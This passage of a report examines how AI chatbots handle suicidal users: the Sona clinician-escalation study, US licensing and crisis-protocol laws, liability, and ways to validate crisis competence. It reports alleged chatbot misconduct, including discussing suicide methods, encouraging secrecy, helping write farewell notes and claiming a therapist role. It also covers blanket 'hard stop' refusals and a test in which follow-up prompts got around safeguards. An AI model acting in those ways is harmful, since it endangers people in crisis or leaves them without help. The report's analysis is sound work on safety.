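An automatic transfer would also send counselors people whom the detector had flagged by mistake. With the error rates in the illustration, seven out of eight people transferred would not be at risk, and they would occupy counselors while others waited. The chatbot should therefore ask directly about suicide and get the user's agreement before transferring them. Many people would decline, since the survey participants were split on whether they wanted a chatbot to connect them with a human immediately.

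### Clinicians who follow up on the chatbot's conversations

The fullest test of human follow-up so far involved Sona, a purpose-built chatbot for psychological well-being. In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) followed two groups of American adults from online research panels. The first group joined in April 2026, and the second, which included only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, joined in July. The researchers list a company, Digital Therapeutics, among their affiliations.

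Everyone filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, and any answer other than "not at all" to its question about thoughts of death or self-harm triggered an alert. For the July group, Claude Opus 4.7 also screened each full transcript after the conversation ended and raised an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or imminent harm.

After a questionnaire alert, the participant immediately saw crisis numbers and a message that somebody would be in touch. All alerts also went to a Slack channel, where the first available clinician claimed the case by posting an eyes emoji and then called the participant. The clinician asked four standard questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts and, if the participant answered yes to any of them, asked whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. If necessary, the clinician then did a fuller assessment and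 made a safety plan. If the participant didn't pick up, the clinician emailed resources and called up to three more times over the next three days. In July, clinicians could also send text messages.

| | April group | July group, over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People flagged | 81 (13%) | 172 (26.5%) |
| Alerts | 81 | 284 |
| Median time until first attempt to reach them | 5.4 minutes | 7 minutes |
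| People reached | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |
| People who answered the clinician's questions | 22 | 53 |
| People with suicidal thoughts at that moment | 0 | 1 |

Clinicians responded within an hour in every case with a recorded time, but for the July group, Glasner and colleagues could calculate the time for only 91 of the 284 alerts. Staff covered weekday business hours in April and 24 hours a day from Monday to Friday in July. The researchers gave the questionnaires only when staff were on duty, but people could talk to Sona at any time, and 16% of the alerts from conversations came at weekends.

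Clinicians often tried to reach people without success, and more than half of those flagged in each group never spoke or wrote to a clinician. Text messages may partly explain the higher rate in July, since they accounted for 28 of the 98 successful contacts, while email accounted for only five. Most of the people clinicians reached were already in mental health treatment.

The clinicians mostly found past or less immediate risk. Of the 71 sets of questions completed in July, 30 showed no current concern, 40 showed recent suicidal thoughts or a past attempt, and one showed acute risk. Fifteen people completed safety plans.

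The person at acute risk first triggered an alert on joining the study but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later, the person triggered another alert and answered by text, describing suicidal thoughts and concrete plans but declining to make a safety plan. The clinician couldn't reach the person's emergency contact and asked the county's crisis service for a welfare check. Police made contact in person, and the participant denied any intent to die and did not go to the hospital. The average response time of 11 minutes does not reflect this case, in which the participant first responded a month after the first alert.

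Many of the people whom clinicians couldn't reach kept using the chatbot. Of 155 such people in the two groups, 103 talked to Sona again after the alert, in a total of 990 conversations. For them, the chatbot was the only part of the service still in contact. A well-staffed handover therefore doesn't remove the need to train the model to respond appropriately when a user who has ignored three phone calls comes back to talk.

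The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't estimate how often the system missed cases. Clinicians reviewed the available conversations of people who had already triggered an alert and found no missed cases of active suicidal thoughts. But they did not review the conversations of people who had triggered no alert, where most missed cases would presumably be.

They also tested the transcript classifier on conversations that four experts had labeled. It caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged two of 309 with no warning signs. These are excellent results, but the comparison left out ambiguous conversations, and the test was too small to predict the workload on a large platform. The false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.3%, or about 2,000 to 23,000 false alarms among a million mostly safe users.

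The study had no comparison group, so it shows that clinicians can run such a system but not that the system makes anyone safer. Even this system acts only after the conversation. A stricter design would have a clinician approve every reply before the user sees it. That would prevent some errors, but users would lose the immediate answers that draw people to chatbots at night.

### Privacy and fear of the police

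People can change what they say when they are told that a human may step in. Glasner and colleagues told participants in advance that some answers could lead to a call, and they suspect that this made some people underreport suicidal thoughts. Some of those who never answered may also have been avoiding the clinicians. Similarly, according to Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, teenagers are reluctant to seek help in person because they fear it will automatically involve their caregivers. Alerts to parents could lead such teenagers to hide their thoughts from the chatbot as well.

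Stepping in without a clear warning would be worse. Of seven Sona users interviewed after triggering alerts, several had been surprised to hear from a real person, including some who remembered the notice that this could happen. Most of those quoted were glad of the call, and one said it made them feel that people were concerned about them. But another was uncomfortable giving emergency contacts' numbers to someone who had called unexpectedly. One proposed a separate page at sign-up saying "we might call you if we think it's necessary." People who welcomed the call were probably more willing to be interviewed.

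Fear of the police is common, but police involvement was rare in the Sona study, where one of the 365 alerts led to a welfare check. A chatbot can truthfully tell a frightened user, as Koko's did, that such cases are uncommon, as long as it doesn't promise that they never happen.

Trusted Contact moves this decision to someone with less training and less information. OpenAI advises the contact to call emergency services if the person may be in immediate danger, but doesn't describe sending them itself. A crisis counselor can ask questions, try less invasive options and consult a supervisor before requesting a rescue. A friend who receives a two-sentence alert and gets no answer on the phone may well decide that calling the police is safest.

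### Who answers for a missed flag

KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* (2026) reported that Google announced its new crisis features amid a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots foster emotional dependence and lead users to harm themselves. Lawsuits give companies a reason to add safeguards, but may also make them wary of the most useful ones. If an employee reads a conversation and decides not to send an alert, a bereaved family can cite that decision against the company, which would have no such decision to defend if it only displayed a phone number.

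Saying it didn't look for danger is a poor defense for a company whose software had already detected it. Maria Raine complained that ChatGPT knew about her son's plan and did nothing. A company could instead alert a user's contacts whenever there is any doubt. That would protect it against some claims but send many more false alarms to friends and parents, who might stop taking them seriously.

Sona's system creates more accountability than a banner does because it repeatedly prompts clinicians until they record what they did about an alert. All 365 alerts had a documented outcome. An outside reviewer could use such records to find where a handover failed, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use them too. Even a well-run system would miss people. At ChatGPT's size, the detector in the illustration would miss 90,000 at-risk users every week. A company therefore can't responsibly promise that someone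 will always be alerted, but it can promise to tell users what it monitors, when a human will look and what happens if nobody answers.

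## What licensing and product law allow

In most of the United States, a company may train a general-purpose chatbot to ask about suicide, calm the user and refer them to people who can help. The legal risk rises when the company offers therapy, lets the chatbot claim a professional title or advertises it as a treatment. The legal limits are unclear, partly because states wrote their licensing laws for humans.

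### Scope-of-practice rules without a practitioner

States restrict mental health work in two main ways. Title protection reserves titles such as "psychologist" for people who hold the license. Practice protection bars unlicensed people from certain work, usually diagnosing and treating mental disorders, whatever they call themselves. States exempt some helpers whose work overlaps with a clinician's, commonly clergy and often volunteers or peer supporters, as long as they don't pose as clinicians.

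Rules on professional titles are fairly easy to apply to software, because a regulator only has to find the protected term and the company responsible for it. California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends the state's title laws to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses protected terms in its advertising or replies. It also bans wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice, but a chatbot can still give the same advice without the title.

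Practice rules are harder to apply because software can't take an exam or lose a license. Lawmakers have to treat the company as the practitioner instead. Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) does this for services that would be professional care "if provided by a natural person." Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054* bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it.

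The exemptions fit software worst. Illinois exempts peer support, but only by people who have lived through a mental health condition or recovery from substance use, and religious counseling, but only by clergy acting within their religious duties. A chatbot has no such experience or duties, and even its free version is a company's product rather than volunteer work. The most promising exemption covers self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, and Nevada has a similar one. A company could argue that a chatbot leading someone through a breathing exercise is an interactive self-help book. That argument weakens as the chatbot tailors its responses more closely to one person's circumstances.

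Six laws from 2025 illustrate the main approaches:

| Law | Who is covered | Main rule | Penalty | Is a general-purpose chatbot inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0054 | Anyone offering therapy to the public | A licensed professional must conduct it | Up to $10,000 per violation | Unclear |
| Nevada, AB 406 | Anyone operating or providing an AI system | No claims to provide mental health care, and no system "specifically programmed" to provide it | Up to $15,000 per violation | Yes for claims, probably not for programming |
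| Utah, HB 452 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclosure that it is AI, limits on data sharing and advertising | Up to $2,500 per violation | Only if people would reasonably see it as mental health help |
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A published crisis protocol | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | Probably |
| New York, Article 47 | Operators of AI companions | A crisis protocol and reminders that it isn't human | Up to $15,000 per day | Depends on its features |
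| California, AB 489 | Developers and deployers of AI | No words implying a health care license | Action by licensing boards, with each use a separate violation | Yes |

### The laws on AI therapy

Illinois law defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. A crisis conversation is meant to improve someone's state of mind, so a strict regulator could argue that a well-trained chatbot is providing therapy. The company would answer that its product is a general assistant and that crisis intervention is not therapy, which is why volunteers can do it. The law doesn't mention crisis intervention, so either reading is possible.

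Nevada's narrower definition covers diagnosing, treating or preventing mental illness and emotional or behavioral disorders in the way clinicians typically do. A chatbot that introduced itself as a user's personal therapist, as ChatGPT did to Sophie Rottenberg, would be using a title the law forbids. But she had asked it to play that role, and a company breaks this part of the law only if it "knowingly" causes or programs the statement.

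For training, the most important words in the Nevada law are "specifically programmed." A model that writes code, plans meals and responds to crises is not specifically programmed for mental health care in the ordinary sense, though the state might still argue that the company had built a mental health service inside a general one. A developer that trained its model only for the limited role would have a good defense, because a teacher or volunteer can do the same things without a license. The defense would be much weaker if the developer had trained the model to deliver a full course of dialectical behavior therapy.

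Utah allows mental health chatbots but regulates them. Under the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), a chatbot falls into this category if it holds conversations like those a person would have with a therapist and either the supplier represents, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help someone manage a mental health condition. A company can't avoid regulation just by not using the word "therapy," because what a reasonable person would believe also counts. The definition excludes software that only analyzes what someone writes in order to connect them with a human therapist.

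Utah also gives suppliers a defense against state accusations of unlicensed practice if they file a written safety policy and follow it. The policy has to describe, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company tests the chatbot before and after release, and how it responds in real time to an acute risk of physical harm. Of the six laws, only this one clearly rewards a company for preparing its chatbot well, though the defense doesn't cover wrongful-death suits.

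Illinois and Nevada, by contrast, may restrict a supervised chatbot more than an unsupervised one, even though their laws are intended to put qualified people in charge. In Illinois, a licensed professional may not let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states or communicate therapeutically with them, which includes offering emotional support. Nevada lets clinicians use AI only for administrative work, not in direct care. A therapist who supervised a crisis chatbot for patients between appointments could therefore face a penalty, while a company whose chatbot had no clinical supervision might fall outside the law.

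### Laws that require a crisis protocol

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots used "only" for customer service, productivity and similar purposes. That exemption probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because people confide in them as well as using them for productivity. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warned that the law might apply to chatbots that weren't designed purely for social use.

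Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many referrals they made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees.

A hard stop would satisfy the referral requirement. The law may even encourage one, because the annual report must cover any protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user." A cautious lawyer could read this as a reason to keep the chatbot from discussing suicide at all, including asking about it. Legislators more likely meant harmful content. Anthropic says it aims to prevent content that "promotes or facilitates" suicide or self-harm. Under that wording, Claude can still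 ask directly about suicide and help someone through the night.

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), in effect since November 2025, defines an AI companion more narrowly, as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market primarily for efficiency, research or technical help.

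Crisis training could make a chatbot more likely to meet that definition. If a student asks for help with an exam and mentions feeling like a burden, a trained chatbot may ask about suicide, which goes beyond the request. But the consequences of meeting the definition are mild. The operator would have to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, refer the user to a crisis service, and remind users at the start and every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. A company that trains its models for crises should be doing most of this anyway.

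### What changed in 2026

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont alongside Illinois and Nevada, but "ban" is too strong for some of them. Tennessee only forbids people to advertise or represent an AI system as a qualified mental health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). Rhode Island copied Illinois's structure almost word for word. Colorado's law also limits how licensed clinicians use AI. The state enacted it in June and it took effect in August, according to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026).

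More states now require crisis protocols. Moen counted 12 companion-chatbot laws in 11 states by late October. Oregon's and Washington's take effect on January 1, 2027. Oregon's lets people sue for $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Nebraska and Idaho passed laws on "conversational AI" that take effect in July 2027.

California nearly joined the states that restrict AI therapy. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have barred AI from providing or advertising psychotherapy. The vote was 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a post on a blog about medicine and AI, reports that he found the restrictions too broad, partly because clinicians would have had to directly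 approve routine screening results.

Newsom signed SB 1119, which protects minors who use companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) explains that operators will need independent child-safety audits, and that a child who is actually harmed by a violation, or the child's parent, can sue. He also signed AB 1979, which Nonalgorithmic describes as barring AI from independently performing functions that the state reserves for license holders. The law's effect on chatbot companies may depend heavily on how far it applies beyond health facilities.

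Congress has passed no law on AI therapy. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal those laws by itself, so companies still have to follow them. In September 2026, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale.

### Whom the license protects

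Supporters of these laws point out that patients can't easily judge a therapist's competence, and that bad therapy can do serious harm before anyone notices. Illinois legislator Barbara Hernandez compared AI therapy to having stomach pain diagnosed by someone who had only pretended to train as a doctor (Illinois House Democrats, 2025). Licensing also gives patients somewhere to complain and the state a way to stop dangerous practitioners.

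Critics think professions back these measures to protect their own market. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *SB 903*, lists the state's associations of psychologists and of marriage and family therapists, and a health workers' union, among the groups behind the bill. Nevada's social workers led the push for that state's law. NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* describes unregulated AI as a threat to both public safety and the "integrity of licensed professionals." This doesn't prove a selfish motive, since the people who treat suicidal patients are also the most likely to notice the danger, but they do have something to gain from keeping competitors out.

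The shortage of therapists strengthens the case against a ban. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office supporting SB 903, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that Nevada may be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment, but no trial has yet shown that general-purpose chatbots are safe and effective for suicidal people.

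The critics are more persuasive about how these laws work than about who wanted them. A competent person can qualify for a license but software can't, however good it becomes, so a licensing requirement bans software unless a clinician runs the service. A rule that protected patients without protecting the profession would set a standard that a chatbot could meet or fail. Utah's filed safety policy comes closest to such a rule. The supporters' case is strongest against products sold as therapy, where the customer relies on a claim of competence, and much weaker against a chatbot that asks someone about suicide and helps them call a friend.

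### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease or other condition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intended use from evidence such as labels, advertising, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. The same model could therefore be an ordinary assistant or a device, depending on how its maker describes it. The FDA generally leaves low-risk products alone if their makers claim only that they help people relax or handle stress, but a claim to treat depression makes the product a device.

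Training a model to recognize suicidal thoughts and refer people to 988 probably doesn't change its intended use by itself, but advertising that the chatbot reduces suicide attempts may well do so. A disclaimer helps, but it may not be enough if the product's design and marketing contradict it.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, discussed mental health devices built on generative AI on November 6, 2025. The agency had not yet authorized any. Members considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. They thought it could widen access, but wanted good clinical evidence, monitoring after release and a way to bring in a human when a patient became suicidal. A version sold without a prescription worried them more, because no clinician would have assessed the patient first. The committee only advises the FDA, and it was discussing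 products that claim to treat illness, so the meeting changed little for general-purpose chatbots.

The European Union also considers a manufacturer's stated purpose for its software. A chatbot intended for diagnosis or treatment must meet the EU's medical device rules and may count as high-risk under its AI Act. General-purpose chatbots face lighter duties, such as making clear to users that they are dealing with AI. A new EU directive treats software as a product for liability purposes and covers medically recognized psychological harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

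The United Kingdom's medicines regulator similarly considers what a mental health product is for and what it does. British law restricts professional titles less than American law does. It protects "clinical psychologist" but lets anyone call themselves a counselor or psychotherapist, so a British version of the Illinois Act could not rely on an existing general therapy license.

### What plaintiffs have to prove

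Families who sue AI companies over a death mostly argue that the chatbot was a defective product, that the company failed to warn users about the chatbot's dangers, or that the company was negligent. The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because strict liability generally applies only to products. Under strict liability, a family doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. In California, the family can instead show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or that the design's risks outweighed its benefits. The family still has to prove that the defect contributed to the death.

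An early ruling favored this approach. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a companion chatbot proceed insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026 without a verdict. The distinction is hard to apply to crisis training, because a model's wording is both expression and a result of design.

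Private plaintiffs can also invoke licensing law. In a claim under California's law against unfair business practices, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI practiced psychology without a license. If courts accept that argument, families could rely on a licensing rule in their own suits even where only a state agency can impose fines for breaking it.

State attorneys general can instead claim that a company misled consumers. Such a claim centers on what the company told them, and a state can often win one without proving that the chatbot caused a particular death. Tech Policy Press, in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, after Florida had sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical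 advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

### Whether a hard stop is legally safer

A company's lawyers have several reasons to prefer a hard stop. Under a common rule of negligence law, someone with no duty to help a stranger can take one on by starting to help, and is then liable if their carelessness makes the danger worse or if the person comes to harm by relying on them. A company takes on very little responsibility when its chatbot says "call 988" and stops, but more when the chatbot spends an hour making a safety plan with the user. The longer conversation also leaves more text for a lawyer to quote in a lawsuit.

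The Raine family's case rests partly on this difference, since the family faults OpenAI for dropping the rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. A family would have a much harder time building a case on a refusal. If someone reads a correct crisis number, closes the app and dies, the transcript contains little to hold against the company, even if the refusal made them give up.

Improving a chatbot's crisis training can also create legal risk. Courts usually don't let plaintiffs use a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence, but California doesn't apply that rule to strict product liability claims. Families in the coordinated San Francisco cases could therefore try to use better crisis training as evidence that older versions of ChatGPT were defective.

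However, a hard stop protects the company only in conversations where it appears. Models miss indirect signs, and users can rephrase a request or present it as fiction. If the company relied on the hard stop and neglected training, an unprepared model would then be talking to someone in danger. The most damaging allegations in current suits are that a chatbot discussed suicide methods, encouraged secrecy or helped with a farewell note. Good crisis training would teach a model not to do these things, and evidence of that training would help the company argue that it had taken reasonable care.

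A company's legal exposure depends on both what it trains its chatbot to do and what it tells the public. Training for the limited role probably lowers exposure, because it prevents some of the worst replies and adds few promises. Training for open-ended counseling raises it, because the chatbot takes on a larger role and moves closer to practice that states reserve for clinicians. Calling the product a counselor raises exposure under almost every law discussed here, however good the training is. Anthropic's protocol is safer in this respect because it has Claude support users without presenting it as a therapist.

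Few court rulings bear directly on this, so a cautious company may still choose the hard stop. Saltz and Leibowicz found that AI labs were developing their responses to suicide largely in isolation, partly because legal sensitivity limited what they would share. A lab that has learned which replies go wrong may keep its findings private for fear that they will turn up in a lawsuit.

Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting companies that meet a demanding public standard, as Kaveladze and colleagues propose. The protection would have to depend on how the chatbot performs, because otherwise a company could get immunity just by completing paperwork. Such a rule is hard to write. Utah's law, for example, requires a supplier that wants to use its defense to have procedures for testing that its chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a licensed therapist, but it doesn't specify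 how to measure either risk.

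## How a chatbot's competence could be validated

Utah's comparison with a licensed therapist is hard to apply because no single test could settle it. A developer that wants to show that its chatbot is competent in a crisis needs a sequence of tests, beginning with cheap ones that put nobody at risk:

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rubric | What clinicians want from a reply | Whether such replies keep anyone safer |
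| Simulated users | How the chatbot behaves in thousands of dangerous conversations | Whether real people write like that |
| Agreement with clinicians | Whether an automated score can stand in for a clinician's | Whether the clinicians are right |
| Blind comparison with crisis counselors | Whether the chatbot does the job as well as the people who do it now | What happens after the conversation |
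| Supervised deployment | How the chatbot fails with real users | Whether those users would have done better without it |
| Randomized trial | Whether it makes people safer | Whether the next version will too |
| Monitoring and retesting | Whether its performance has changed | Anything the monitor doesn't look for |

Researchers have done a lot of work on the first three and much less on the rest.

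### Whether clinicians agree on a good reply

If two clinicians score the same reply differently, the chatbot's score depends on who rated it. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. To check DistressBench, Rein and colleagues had three licensed clinicians judge whether replies met 2,908 criteria. Any two clinicians agreed about 83% of the time, compared with about 54% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.64, which is decent but far from perfect.

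VERA-MH did somewhat better. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had six clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read much like kappa. All three gave the same rating about 75% of the time. When two disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm," the two ends of the scale. Because the worst fault decides the rating, a disagreement over one item can move a reply from the highest rating to the lowest.

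A third group of experts hardly agreed. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies to single messages on eight five-point scales. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Replies about suicide were among the most disputed.

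In interviews afterwards, one psychiatrist said their first question was whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third thought a chatbot must state its limits explicitly because it can't know a user's culture or circumstances. This psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5 for boundaries, mostly because they didn't do this. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

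The Spring Health clinicians probably agreed more because they shared an employer, had trained on the rubric and received feedback between rounds. They also answered narrower questions. Jafari and colleagues chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. Training raters to agree is legitimate, and crisis lines also train staff to follow a common policy. But the resulting agreement only shows that people can apply a standard consistently, and doesn't establish that the profession shares it.

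Rein and colleagues saw the same contrast within one group. When their three clinicians made overall judgments of individual replies, deciding whether each was safe and whether they would send it, agreement fell to about 0.03 and 0.05, barely better than chance.

The share of criteria a reply met was also only weakly related to these overall judgments. Clinicians judged that the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria and that the replies they wouldn't send met 58.2%. Rein and colleagues therefore advise against reading a DistressBench score as a measure of the care a chatbot delivers.

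### What disagreement means for a pass mark

If a regulator required a score of at least 3 out of 5 for boundaries, the psychiatrists' ratings suggest that the first psychiatrist would pass essentially every reply and the third would fail at least 92%. Averaging a 4 from one and a 2 from the other would give a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. More examiners would reduce random error, but they wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must keep reminding people that it is a machine.

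OpenAI reported 71–77% agreement among experts, which corresponds to a kappa of only 0.4 to 0.5 if the experts considered about half the replies desirable. A requirement that 95% of replies be "desirable" would then be less strict than it sounds, because another panel might reject many of the same replies.

Some of this disagreement comes from vague rubrics. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed on about 90% of the criteria about crisis resources but only 75% of those about recognizing distress. The instructions didn't specify whether a reply had to name the danger or could just act on it. Clearer instructions would probably prevent much of that disagreement.

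The remaining disagreement is about values, and a pass mark should depend on it as little as possible. Few clinicians would defend a chatbot that explains a suicide method, writes a farewell note, encourages secrecy or offers no route to help when someone is in obvious danger, so any of these is a good reason to fail it. On disputed matters, such as how often a chatbot should mention its limits, the developer should publish its choice and the range of expert opinion so that users and regulators can object to the choice.

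### Simulated users and LLM judges

Simulated users let a developer test conversations that would be unethical to arrange with real people. Bentley and colleagues created ten fictional people, had three language models play each one, and paired every version with three chatbots. Clinicians found the characters mostly realistic as people with mental health problems (a median of 4 out of 5) but less realistic in how they wrote (3 out of 5). The clinicians also complained that the characters repeated themselves.

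The characters also didn't always behave as instructed. According to Bentley and colleagues, clinicians' ratings of a character's suicide risk matched the intended level 72% of the time, but their ratings of how openly the character disclosed that risk matched only 37%. The errors went in both directions, so the test was not consistently too easy. But the test can't reliably show how a chatbot treats users who only hint at suicidal thoughts, and these are the users current models most often fail to recognize.

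Spring Health has since given the simulated users a memory of what they have already written and increased their number from 10 to 100. Belli and colleagues still cite the earlier validation figures in support of the newer version. The changes may well have improved the test, but someone should validate the newer version too.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated patients with real people and found substantial overlap in their wording. But the real conversations came from studies that had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison can't show that the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

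An LLM judge, a language model that scores replies against a rubric, makes it affordable to grade thousands of these conversations. On the usual measures, such judges do as well as clinicians or better:

| Test | Agreement among clinicians | Agreement between judge and clinicians | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench, Rein and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.73 | Kappa |
| VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.81 | Krippendorff's alpha |
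| K-Bench, Vowels and colleagues | 89.4% | 94.2% | Share of identical ratings |

These results don't show that the judges are better clinicians than the humans. For VERA-MH and K-Bench, the researchers compared the clinicians with each other but compared the judge with the clinicians' consensus, which smooths out individual quirks. DistressBench's judge is also a consensus, since it takes a majority vote of three models. K-Bench's high percentages include many items that nearly every chatbot passes. On the severity of suicide risk, K-Bench's clinicians agreed with each other only 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time.

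The failures a judge misses matter more for safety. The four judges that Bentley and colleagues tested caught 77% to 85% of the ratings that clinicians had marked as high potential for harm. A developer relying on one of them would miss roughly one serious failure in five.

High overall agreement between a judge and clinicians can hide weaker agreement on how to score replies. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a test built on simulated teenagers, the chosen judge matched the majority of clinicians on 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions that scored a reply under an applicable criterion, agreement was lower, at 0.66.

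Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because they can share a bias. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians. Judges can also differ greatly in strictness. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models as therapists, and the average score ranged from 0.67 with the strictest of three judges to 0.86 with the most lenient.

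The choice of judge can determine whether a chatbot passes. When Rein and colleagues replaced their panel of judges, the ranking of chatbots barely changed, but the median score fell from 71.4% to 66.6%. With a pass mark of 70%, the median chatbot would have passed under the first panel but failed under the second. Whoever sets a pass mark needs to specify the judge and its version, and have clinicians read some of the conversations that the judge approved.

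### Examining a chatbot like a crisis counselor

Crisis centers monitor how volunteers handle whole conversations. Medical schools have trained actors play patients so that every student faces a similar case. An examiner could combine these methods by having actors type to either a chatbot or a newly qualified crisis counselor, without telling the actors which.

Independent raters would then score the chatbot and human transcripts with the same checklist, perhaps one based on the 988 network's safety policy. The human transcripts should come from ordinary counselors working regular shifts.

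The closest published comparison measured perceived compassion, which is much narrower than competence. In one experiment in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people rated replies written by AI or by trained hotline responders. The AI replies averaged 4.08 for compassion and the responders' replies 3.47. The AI's advantage was 0.83 points when raters didn't know who wrote each reply and 0.38 when they did, which shows why blinding is necessary.

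The raters were third parties, and some of the messages described happy events, so the result is not evidence about keeping a suicidal person safe. A blind comparison should give compassion less weight than whether the person ended the conversation with a plan and someone to contact.

Blinding would be difficult because chatbots write long replies within seconds. The examiner could delay the chatbot's messages and limit their length, but this would test a slightly different product from the one people use, so it would be sensible to run the exam both with and without these changes.

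A chatbot also needs a longer exam than a person. A counselor who has handled twenty role-plays well will probably handle a similar one the next day, but a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time or fail when the wording changes. The examiner would have to repeat each case many times and vary how the actor describes it. The exam should also include the same user returning the next day, because a chatbot remains available after a counselor's shift would have ended.

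### What real conversations add

After testing a chatbot in simulations, a developer can release it to a limited number of consenting adults while clinicians read the conversations and step in when necessary. Therabot's researchers did this during their trial, and Sona's clinicians phoned people after alerts. Supervised release can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, and it protects at least some of the people who encounter them.

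Slingshot's audit of 20,000 real Ash conversations, which Insel cited, shows both the value and the limits of studying actual use. The clearest example of the value is a case that few test designers would have thought of, described in *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026). One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for suicidal thoughts and how close they were to acting on them. When the user later wrote only in this code, Ash's separate safety classifier missed it, but the chatbot understood it and gave crisis resources.

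Stamatis and colleagues also compared Ash's failures in tests with its failures in use. On test prompts about suicide and self-harm, Ash gave harmful replies 0.4% of the time, and 10% of the time after a follow-up meant to get around its safeguards. In the 20,000 real conversations, they found three (0.015%) in which someone was at risk and received no crisis resources. All three involved self-harm rather than suicide. They conclude that tests can misestimate how a chatbot performs in use.

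That conclusion is reasonable, but these percentages aren't comparable. The test prompts were all about dangerous subjects, while most real conversations involved no risk. The test also counted harmful content, whereas the audit counted missing crisis resources. If Ash had shown a crisis number and then written something harmful, it would have failed the test and passed the audit.

The audit also depended on how many times its language model had to flag a conversation before clinicians reviewed it. In the September 2025 batch, one flag in four readings was enough, but the December batch required three, so clinicians reviewed 276 conversations from September and only 68 from December. All three failures came from September. The lack of failures in December may reflect a better chatbot or just the smaller number of conversations reviewed.

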